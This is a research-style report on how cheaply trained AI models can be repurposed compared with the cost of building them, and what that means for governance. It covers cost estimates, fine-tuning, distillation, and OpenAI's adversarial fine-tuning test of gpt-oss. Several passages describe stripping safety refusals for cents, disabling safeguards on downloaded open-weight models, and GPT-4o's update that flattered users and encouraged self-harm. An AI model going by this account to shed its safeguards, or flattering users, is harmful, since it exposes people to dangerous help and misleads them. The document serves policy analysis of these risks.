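# The gap between the cost of training frontier AI models and the cost of repurposing them, and what it means for control points

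## What is the gap between creating and repurposing a model, and why does it matter for control?

An AI model is a file of numbers. Producing that file for one of the most capable systems now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Once the file exists, changing what the model does can cost a few dollars. This gap matters for control because only a small number of organisations train models at the largest scale, so a government can find them and set conditions. A great many people can modify an existing model on hardware they own or rent.

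### From training data to a released model

The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths of these connections are called the model's weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A model's weights are random at the start of training, so it can't yet do anything useful.

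Pretraining gives the weights their values. The developer runs trillions of words and word fragments through the network, which predicts each fragment from the ones before it. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations, and it rises with the number of weights and the amount of data.

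The pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into a product by training it further on examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning to reward outputs that human judges prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. A growing share of recent progress has come from this stage, so the cost of creating a model should include it. Post-training also produces one safeguard, which is much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer usually adds other safeguards in separate software around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful questions and answers.

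The developer then decides who gets the weights. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Someone who only wants to alter the model needs neither. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run the model themselves can trivially switch off the filters, so the filters offer little protection after a download.

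The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small, chosen dataset. The weights again shift after each error, but the network already has grammar, facts and some reasoning, so a little data has a large effect. If a developer pretrained a model on ten trillion word fragments and a user fine-tunes it on ten million, the fine-tuning takes roughly a millionth of the arithmetic that pretraining did.

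Memory can be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic, because ordinary fine-tuning stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a block of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, LoRA trains two thin tables, one of 10,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 10,000, and multiplies them to get a full-sized correction. This means training 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. According to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), LoRA cut the number of trained values in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000 and seemed to work as well as full fine-tuning. Combining LoRA with weights stored at lower numerical precision cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning about 15-fold.

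Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. It does not require the teacher's weights, so it works even on closed models, whose answers are for sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it spreads capabilities but cannot directly advance the frontier.

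### The two costs and the ratio between them

The creation cost is what it costs to train a model of a given capability for the first time. The repurposing cost is what it costs to make an existing model do something its developer did not intend or provide for. Dividing one by the other gives the size of the gap:

ratio = creation cost ÷ repurposing cost

Both costs in the formula are less precise than they look. Creation cost may cover only the final training run, or it may include the failed experiments, salaries and data that led up to it. Repurposing cost depends on the aim. Removing refusals relies on abilities the model already has, while adding an ability it lacks takes suitable data and the expertise to prepare it, which may cost far more than the chips. The modification also has to be made only once. Tse and colleagues observe that a single tampered copy can reach many users. Each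 of those users pays for little more than a download.

Three researchers at the software company Salesforce made an early estimate of both costs. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) estimated that it cost $50,000 to train XLNet, $60,000 to train RoBERTa and $250,000 to train GPT-2, all prominent language models at the time. Fine-tuning BERT, a similar model from Google, on a standard set of questions cost about $3. Training therefore cost roughly 17,000 to 83,000 times as much as fine-tuning. The comparison is loose because BERT is not among the models with a training price, the training figures leave out the search for a good design, and answering benchmark questions is a harmless skill that is fairly easy to teach.

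The paper was mainly about consequences. Earlier that year, OpenAI had held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that it would be used for fake news and spam. A student with computing resources from Google then reportedly reproduced it. Varshney and colleagues doubted that developers would keep restraining themselves in a field that competes on public leaderboards. They were more struck by how users adapted existing models. Within a year of BERT's release, people had adapted it for clinical medicine, patent law and story generation. An earlier image model had become the basis for DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude images of women. Rules that bound only the producers of models would not have covered any of these uses. The researchers suggested that producers and users share responsibility, and that monitoring continue after release, as it does for medicines.

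### What makes a strong control point

A control point is a place in the making, spreading or use of AI where an intervention can change what happens downstream. Four tests help to tell a strong one from a weak one:

- Few actors pass through it, so an authority can deal with each of them.
- Their activity is visible, or would be with reasonable reporting.
- The step is necessary: the outcome cannot occur unless somebody has taken it.
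- It is hard to route around. An actor who meets the control has no easy alternative, such as another country, another supplier or a copy of somebody else's work.

These tests resemble the properties that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain why AI chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four properties, because authorities can detect chips, count them and deny people access to them, and very few companies make them. They rate a finished model high on concentration, since few organisations can produce one, but low on detectability.

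Outsiders can bypass controls on frontier pretraining once a model's weights are public, because they can download the model instead of training one. Otherwise, pretraining looks like a strong control point. Every frontier model has to be pretrained, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that leading technology companies do most of this work. The machines sit in buildings that can cover several football fields and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes.

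Fine-tuning is a weak control point because most firms and many individuals can afford it. It is also hard to detect. Sastry and colleagues warn that a copy of a model can run on so little hardware that finding the computers involved is extremely difficult. Control over the expensive training step therefore lasts only until the model gets out, after which too many people and firms can fine-tune it for anyone to monitor them all.

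Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it could not reliably stop people using copies they already have. Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

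A developer that never publishes its weights has only partial protection. Someone might steal them, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Other developers' open-weight models also catch up, after around three months on average, according to an estimate cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

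The argument applies less fully to the largest open-weight models, which take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Closed models can also be repurposed cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost below $0.20, compromised the safety training of a closed model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. On this view, restricting downloads leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. This is a fair point about safety training but a weaker one about control, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data, refuse a customer or close the service, and nobody can do the same for a model that has been downloaded.

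### Why enriched uranium is easier to control

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of AI models to the processing of nuclear material. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories produce chips, and data centres use them to turn data into models. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Governments have managed the nuclear process for decades, though imperfectly, with export controls, inspections and careful records of who holds what. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

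The comparison with uranium enrichment does not hold for the end product. A kilogram of enriched uranium is in one place at a time, and its radioactivity helps inspectors find it. Producing a second kilogram requires more enrichment, whereas a trained model can be duplicated by transferring a file.

People can copy nuclear weapon designs, but a design is often not enough without the material. With AI, they can copy the finished product. Published weights would let someone with moderate expertise use a model without the computing power needed to train it, bypassing any control that depends on people needing that computing power. Adapting a model to a new use is also cheaper, because fine-tuning doesn't require large, expensive facilities or specialised reagents. Varshney and colleagues pointed out that repurposing nuclear technology requires such facilities and that genetic engineering requires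 such reagents.

### Falling costs and a wider circle of users

The cost of repurposing a model has changed over time. In 2023, Chan and colleagues argued that research was making fine-tuning more accessible in two ways. Methods such as LoRA reduce the total cost. Other techniques let people split the cost, either by training one model together on computers in different places or by fine-tuning separate models and merging them.

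Chan and colleagues base their argument about misuse on costs and benefits. Some people who might want to carry out a chemical attack hold back because it would cost them slightly more than they expect to gain. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change their motives, but a model tuned to coach an attacker lowers the cost of an attack, which makes it worthwhile for some of them. Defenders also benefit from cheap fine-tuning, but Chan and colleagues doubted that this would cancel the effect, because states that try to trace an attack mostly lack sensors in the right places, and a better model doesn't supply those. Oversight also becomes harder when people can share the cost of fine-tuning, because capable models, some from anonymous developers, may multiply faster than anyone can test them.

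Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for chemical weapons, and that attackers might not find the data to teach a model what it did not know. The first point is now less reassuring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Chan and colleagues also gave weight to the benefits of cheap fine-tuning, which brings models to minority languages that a central developer might never serve, supports independent safety research, and keeps corporations and states from being the only ones able to adapt AI to their purposes.

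Creation costs are falling as well, which suggests an objection. If anyone will soon be able to train a dangerous model from scratch, the price of fine-tuning hardly matters. Chan and colleagues answered with a calculation. Start from $100 million, the reported cost of GPT-4, and halve it every nine months, a rate that other researchers had measured in computer vision. The time until the cost reaches $1,000 is

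t = 9 × log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 150 months,

or about 12 years. The answer is only as good as the halving time: if costs halved twice as fast, the wait would be about six years. Chan and colleagues wanted society to spend the interval on defences such as broad-spectrum antivirals. But those years are available only for as long as nobody publishes the weights of a model with the same capability.

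## How large is the gap in money and computing power?

The cost of creating a frontier model can be ten times as high when it includes the experiments behind the model as well as the final training run, and salaries add to that. The cost of repurposing a model varies far more, from less than a dollar to several million dollars.

### The final training run

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of around $2 an hour, this comes to $490 million. Epoch AI got the same total for an owner of the chips by adding their depreciation during training to the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. But both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague public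 statements by xAI.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, seems to have cost nearly as much. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence to estimate that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of just under $400 million.

Some of the best models of 2026 took less computing power to train than Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold used in some AI laws. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes this figure to Anthropic's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models may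 still have used more, since Anthropic was describing only most of them.

To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is correct for both the H100 and the H800, the H100 version Nvidia made for China. They also assume 15–35% utilisation and a rental price of $1.50–$3.00 an hour. These values put the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at between $120 million and $560 million. The cost of a 2026 model could fall outside that range, because newer chips do more work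 per dollar and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

### How a 2024 forecast has fared

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The cost of the final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million. Extending the trend from GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

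The $40 million is well below the $100 million often quoted for GPT-4, but it covers only electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. Buying the hardware would have cost around $800 million, but the owner could have kept using it afterwards.

With less than a month to go, no public estimate has reached $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, adjusted for inflation. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, whereas the forecast trend would have put it at about $740 million. Tenfold growth in 40 months means costs doubled each year, which is at the bottom of the confidence interval. Grok 4's cost was well above the trend when it came out, and the record has hardly moved since.

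A bolder prediction was less accurate. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained that year, appears to have cost less than half that.

Developers rarely publish their training costs, so one may have passed $1 billion without disclosing it. Anthropic's disclosure suggests another explanation, at least for that company, which advanced the frontier with final training runs that were mostly smaller than Grok 4's while its total spending on computing power grew about fourfold a year. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

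### Experiments and staff

Final training runs take up a small part of research budgets. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of this. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai, which spent $216 million, and 22.6% for MiniMax, which spent $141 million. Both are Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest of the spending went on small-scale trials, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released.

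These percentages are rough. OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

Even so, the shares imply that research and development cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that all the computing behind a model amounted to only 1.2 to 4 times the final run. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted operations, while Denain and Wu count dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. But counting only the final run clearly leaves out most of what a leading company spends to develop a model.

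Only part of the $5 billion should count toward the cost of GPT-4.5, since some of the research will have helped later models. A competitor that already knows which ideas work can skip some of the experiments. Creating a model like GPT-4.5 therefore costs between several hundred million and several billion dollars, with the first developer paying more than those that follow.

Spending in 2026 is much higher. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to the same filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing power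 in 2026, which Epoch AI notes is triple the 2025 figure. That total includes the cost of running models for customers.

Staff are also expensive, but they account for a smaller share of spending than computing power. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of development costs for GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other large models, or 19–33% excluding equity. More recently, Epoch AI found that staff accounted for less than 25% of total expenses at three AI companies, while computing power accounted for 54–62%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a company's total expenses include the cost of serving customers. Anthropic, for example, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to computing power for research and training, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

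A company that wants its own machines must spend even more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Someone who wants to modify a downloaded model can often rent a single server for a few hours or days.

### Weakened refusals and narrow skills

The cheapest change on record is the one mentioned earlier, in which researchers weakened a closed model's refusals for less than $0.20. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dividing the cost of a frontier model by 20 cents gives a ratio in the billions, but the ratio is not very meaningful because a difference of a few cents would change it substantially.

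Fine-tuning a model for a narrow task takes more data, and its computing cost is easy to estimate. The rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters here are another name for weights, and tokens are words or word fragments. The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations for each weight and token. The network needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. The formula counts only active parameters because some large models use a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

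Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 million tokens (enough for 2,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each) takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips and prices, this costs between $2 and $11. In practice it will cost somewhat more, because a model of this size may need several chips to fit in memory, and the user has to pay for them while they load the model and save the results.

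If an expert earns $100 an hour and writes ten examples an hour, 2,000 examples cost $20,000, far more than the chips. Somebody who finds a suitable dataset online pays nothing for it. The cost of training a model in a narrow skill depends mostly on whether the right data already exist.

### Distilling reasoning into a smaller model

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models, including one with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that this took around 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1.

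The computing work for one pass through the data is

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much, and that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 650,000 times as much. A typical 2026 Claude model used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, or 130,000 times as much. The Claude comparison may be the fairest guide to the frontier, because Epoch AI thinks xAI probably trained Grok 4 inefficiently for its size.

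To get a price, assume that the chips run at 25% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour. Then

7.7 × 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 860 chip-hours,

which costs about $1,700. A server with eight chips would finish in four and a half days. With Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilisation and price, the cost is anywhere from $900 to $4,300. Each further pass through the data adds the same amount again.

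Grok 4 cost about 280,000 times as much as this in dollars, which is less than half the ratio in FLOP. The two ratios differ because Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that its chips ran at 57% of the H100's standard peak speed, more than twice the 25% assumed for the student. If xAI's chips had also run at 25%, Grok 4 would have cost about $1.1 billion. This kind of ratio can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that makes little difference when it is in the hundreds of thousands.

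The $1,700 leaves out much larger costs, including what Alibaba spent pretraining the student model before anyone could distil R1 into it. Pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes 2,500 times as much computing as the distillation. The person doing the distilling pays none of the pretraining cost as long as a suitable open-weight model is available. If every developer stopped releasing weights, people would have no new student models to start from.

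Generating the teacher's answers adds to the cost. Producing text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so 4 billion tokens from R1 require 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. At 10% utilisation, generating the answers adds about $1,700, which doubles the total cost. Buying the answers from a closed model's developer could cost more. At $10 per million tokens, for instance, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000, plus the cost of any answers the buyer discarded.

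The cost of the data matters more as distillation gets larger. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to 100 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens would cost about $43,000 in chip time. At the same price of $10 per million tokens, the data would cost $1 million.

Finally, the estimate assumes that the first attempt works. If failed attempts and experiments multiplied the computing bill by ten, as they did for OpenAI in 2024, the distillation would cost $17,000. A fair comparison would then also use OpenAI's full research budget as the creation cost, so the ratio would stay roughly the same.

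### Extended reinforcement learning

Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's many attempts at each task, which a program or another model then grades. Denain and Wu therefore assume only 5–20% utilisation for this kind of training, and a lower range in their appendix.

Few developers disclose how much reinforcement learning they do. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much computing as training the underlying model. Applying those percentages to a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, like DeepSeek-R1, gives 4 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10% utilisation and $2 an hour, that would cost between $220,000 and $6.7 million. These estimates rest on assumptions about another company's models, so they can only indicate the scale.

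The price ranges for all these changes are wide, but they barely overlap. Except for the first row, which is a price that OpenAI charged, they cover chip time only and use the full ranges for utilisation and rental price in Denain and Wu's main text:

| Change to an existing model | Computing work (FLOP) | Price | DeepSeek-R1's training compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not public | Under $0.20 | Unknown |
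| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | $2–$11 | 2,100,000 |
| Distillation into the same model with 4 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | $900–$4,300 | 5,200 |
| Distillation into the same model with 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²² | $23,000–$108,000 | 210 |
| Extended reinforcement learning on a model of DeepSeek-R1's scale | 4 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $84,000–$20 million | 3 to 100 |

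At the top of the range for reinforcement learning, repurposing a model costs about three-quarters as much as creating it. Training DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $9 million if the chips ran at 25% utilisation and cost $2 an hour each. Reinforcement learning with 30% as much computing would cost $6.7 million, because the chips run much less efficiently during reinforcement learning. The developer would also have to build the practice tasks and the programs that grade them. A well-funded company could afford this, but it is far beyond the budget of somebody who rents a server for a weekend.

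## What can cheap repurposing do, and where does it stop being cheap?

A few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing requests, and some extra software can help it make better use of what it has learned. Teaching a model a new subject costs more, and making it better at difficult work in general can cost millions of dollars. People arguing about open-weight models often don't distinguish between these changes. The 20-cent experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals can then look like evidence that anyone could build a model with expertise in biological weapons for the same price.

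### Four kinds of change

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to abilities it already has. A model that refuses to explain how a piece of malicious software works may well have learned the answer in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal, without adding knowledge.

Users can also get more out of a model's existing abilities, often without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer, connecting it to a search engine, or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. The main cost is the extra computing each time the model runs, which is trivial for one task but becomes substantial over a million tasks.

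Adding knowledge is harder because a subject like virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and a fact usually has to appear several times in the training data before a model can recall it reliably. Somebody also has to find or write the right texts. A search engine can fill some gaps, but not when the knowledge is secret or exists only in the habits of experienced laboratory workers.

General ability includes planning, noticing mistakes and finishing long tasks in any subject. A model improves at these mostly through extended reinforcement learning on many varied tasks, which is the most expensive of the changes priced earlier.

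### Measuring a gain in training compute

The standard attempt to measure such improvements dates from 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Each technique had its own benchmark, so they converted the results into a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

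C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would have.

One example involves mathematical word problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the one most likely to be right. Together they beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the improvement was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The copy learned to judge solutions from 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each. At about 200 tokens per solution, that is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. However, answering a question now took about 200 times as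 much computing.

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as high |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
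| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Training on scientific papers, which comes closest to adding knowledge, was by far the most expensive.

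A gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model 20 times better trained overall. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well. The measure also gives enormous values wherever extra training barely helps. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together showed that cheap techniques can achieve what would otherwise take 10 or 100 times as much pretraining. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques.

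The estimates are for 2023 models. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products, so someone who downloads a model in 2026 already has much of this benefit and will probably gain less from adding the same techniques.

### Gains that do not come from the model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three ways a system can improve while the underlying model stays the same.

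Inference gain is the improvement that comes from using more compute when a model runs. A 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it generate many lines of reasoning and combine them. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

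Systems gain comes from tools, narrow fine-tuning and scaffolds, which are programs that divide a job into steps and pass results between copies of a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software. Building a good scaffold takes skill, but anyone can copy the design once it is public.

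Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's knowledge of weapons. Few actors hold such assets. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the gains could be very large. They cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. That figure needs caution because the comparison behind the scientific-papers example directly supports only a 67-fold gain. The higher values come from extrapolating a trend, and Davidson and colleagues wrote that some of them seemed implausibly high.

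Governing AI one model at a time means testing each model before release and fixing what the tests find. Goemans and colleagues argue that this approach largely requires closed models to keep their lead over open-weight ones, because developers can maintain safeguards only on closed models. An attacker who can get the same result by running an open-weight model for longer has no reason to try to get past a closed model's safeguards.

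One objection is that the base model still limits what repurposing can achieve. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, and a scaffold around a weak model would not have achieved the same. Goemans and colleagues accept that the best model may still determine the most that anyone can do, but they reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if that limit stays where it is. The reply is convincing where harm requires a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to break into a poorly defended hospital's computer systems. It is less convincing where attackers and defenders compete, because access to the best model may decide who wins.

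### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested this limit directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still could not afford to build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training techniques to try to make one version of the model as capable as possible in dangerous biology and another in hacking.

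They compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Refusals fell to almost zero with no loss of general ability. Biology scores rose substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by a single point, and was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

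The hacking version hardly improved. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless it received hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, and had little to do with security. More attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hardly on a live system whose owner might notice.

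According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the High level. This supports the view that the base model limits what repurposing can achieve, at least on a budget of this size. Refusals disappeared and browsing brought out more of the model's abilities, but its general skill at long tasks stayed much the same.

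OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, although it also had better training techniques than almost any attacker. The study could also have underestimated the danger because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple scaffolds. They acknowledged that further pretraining might add knowledge that their method could not. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do if attackers fine-tuned them. Their result applies to one model from 2025, and they warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

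### GLM-5.3 and the cost of general ability

A year later, the Chinese developer Z.ai showed that post-training could go further. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, less than eight weeks after GLM-5.2. The *GLM-5.3* model card attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since both use the same base model.

Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise on work resembling a software engineer's. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one task in which the model had to find out why an AI training system was slow, speed it up and prove that the output had not got worse. Some tasks resembled several days of work by a senior engineer, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai needed more of these practice environments than its staff could build, so it used AI agents to build them. Another agent graded the attempts,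 and Z.ai counted its verdicts only if it could tell a correct solution from an unfinished one. *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026), a launch report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes tens of times as many environments for long tasks as before, and a very long period of post-training.

The results were much larger than anything OpenAI had achieved with gpt-oss. All the scores below come from Z.ai's model card except those on the Intelligence Index, an independent combination of nine tests by the firm Artificial Analysis:

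| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 60 | 61 |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 23.8 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacking through such flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 |

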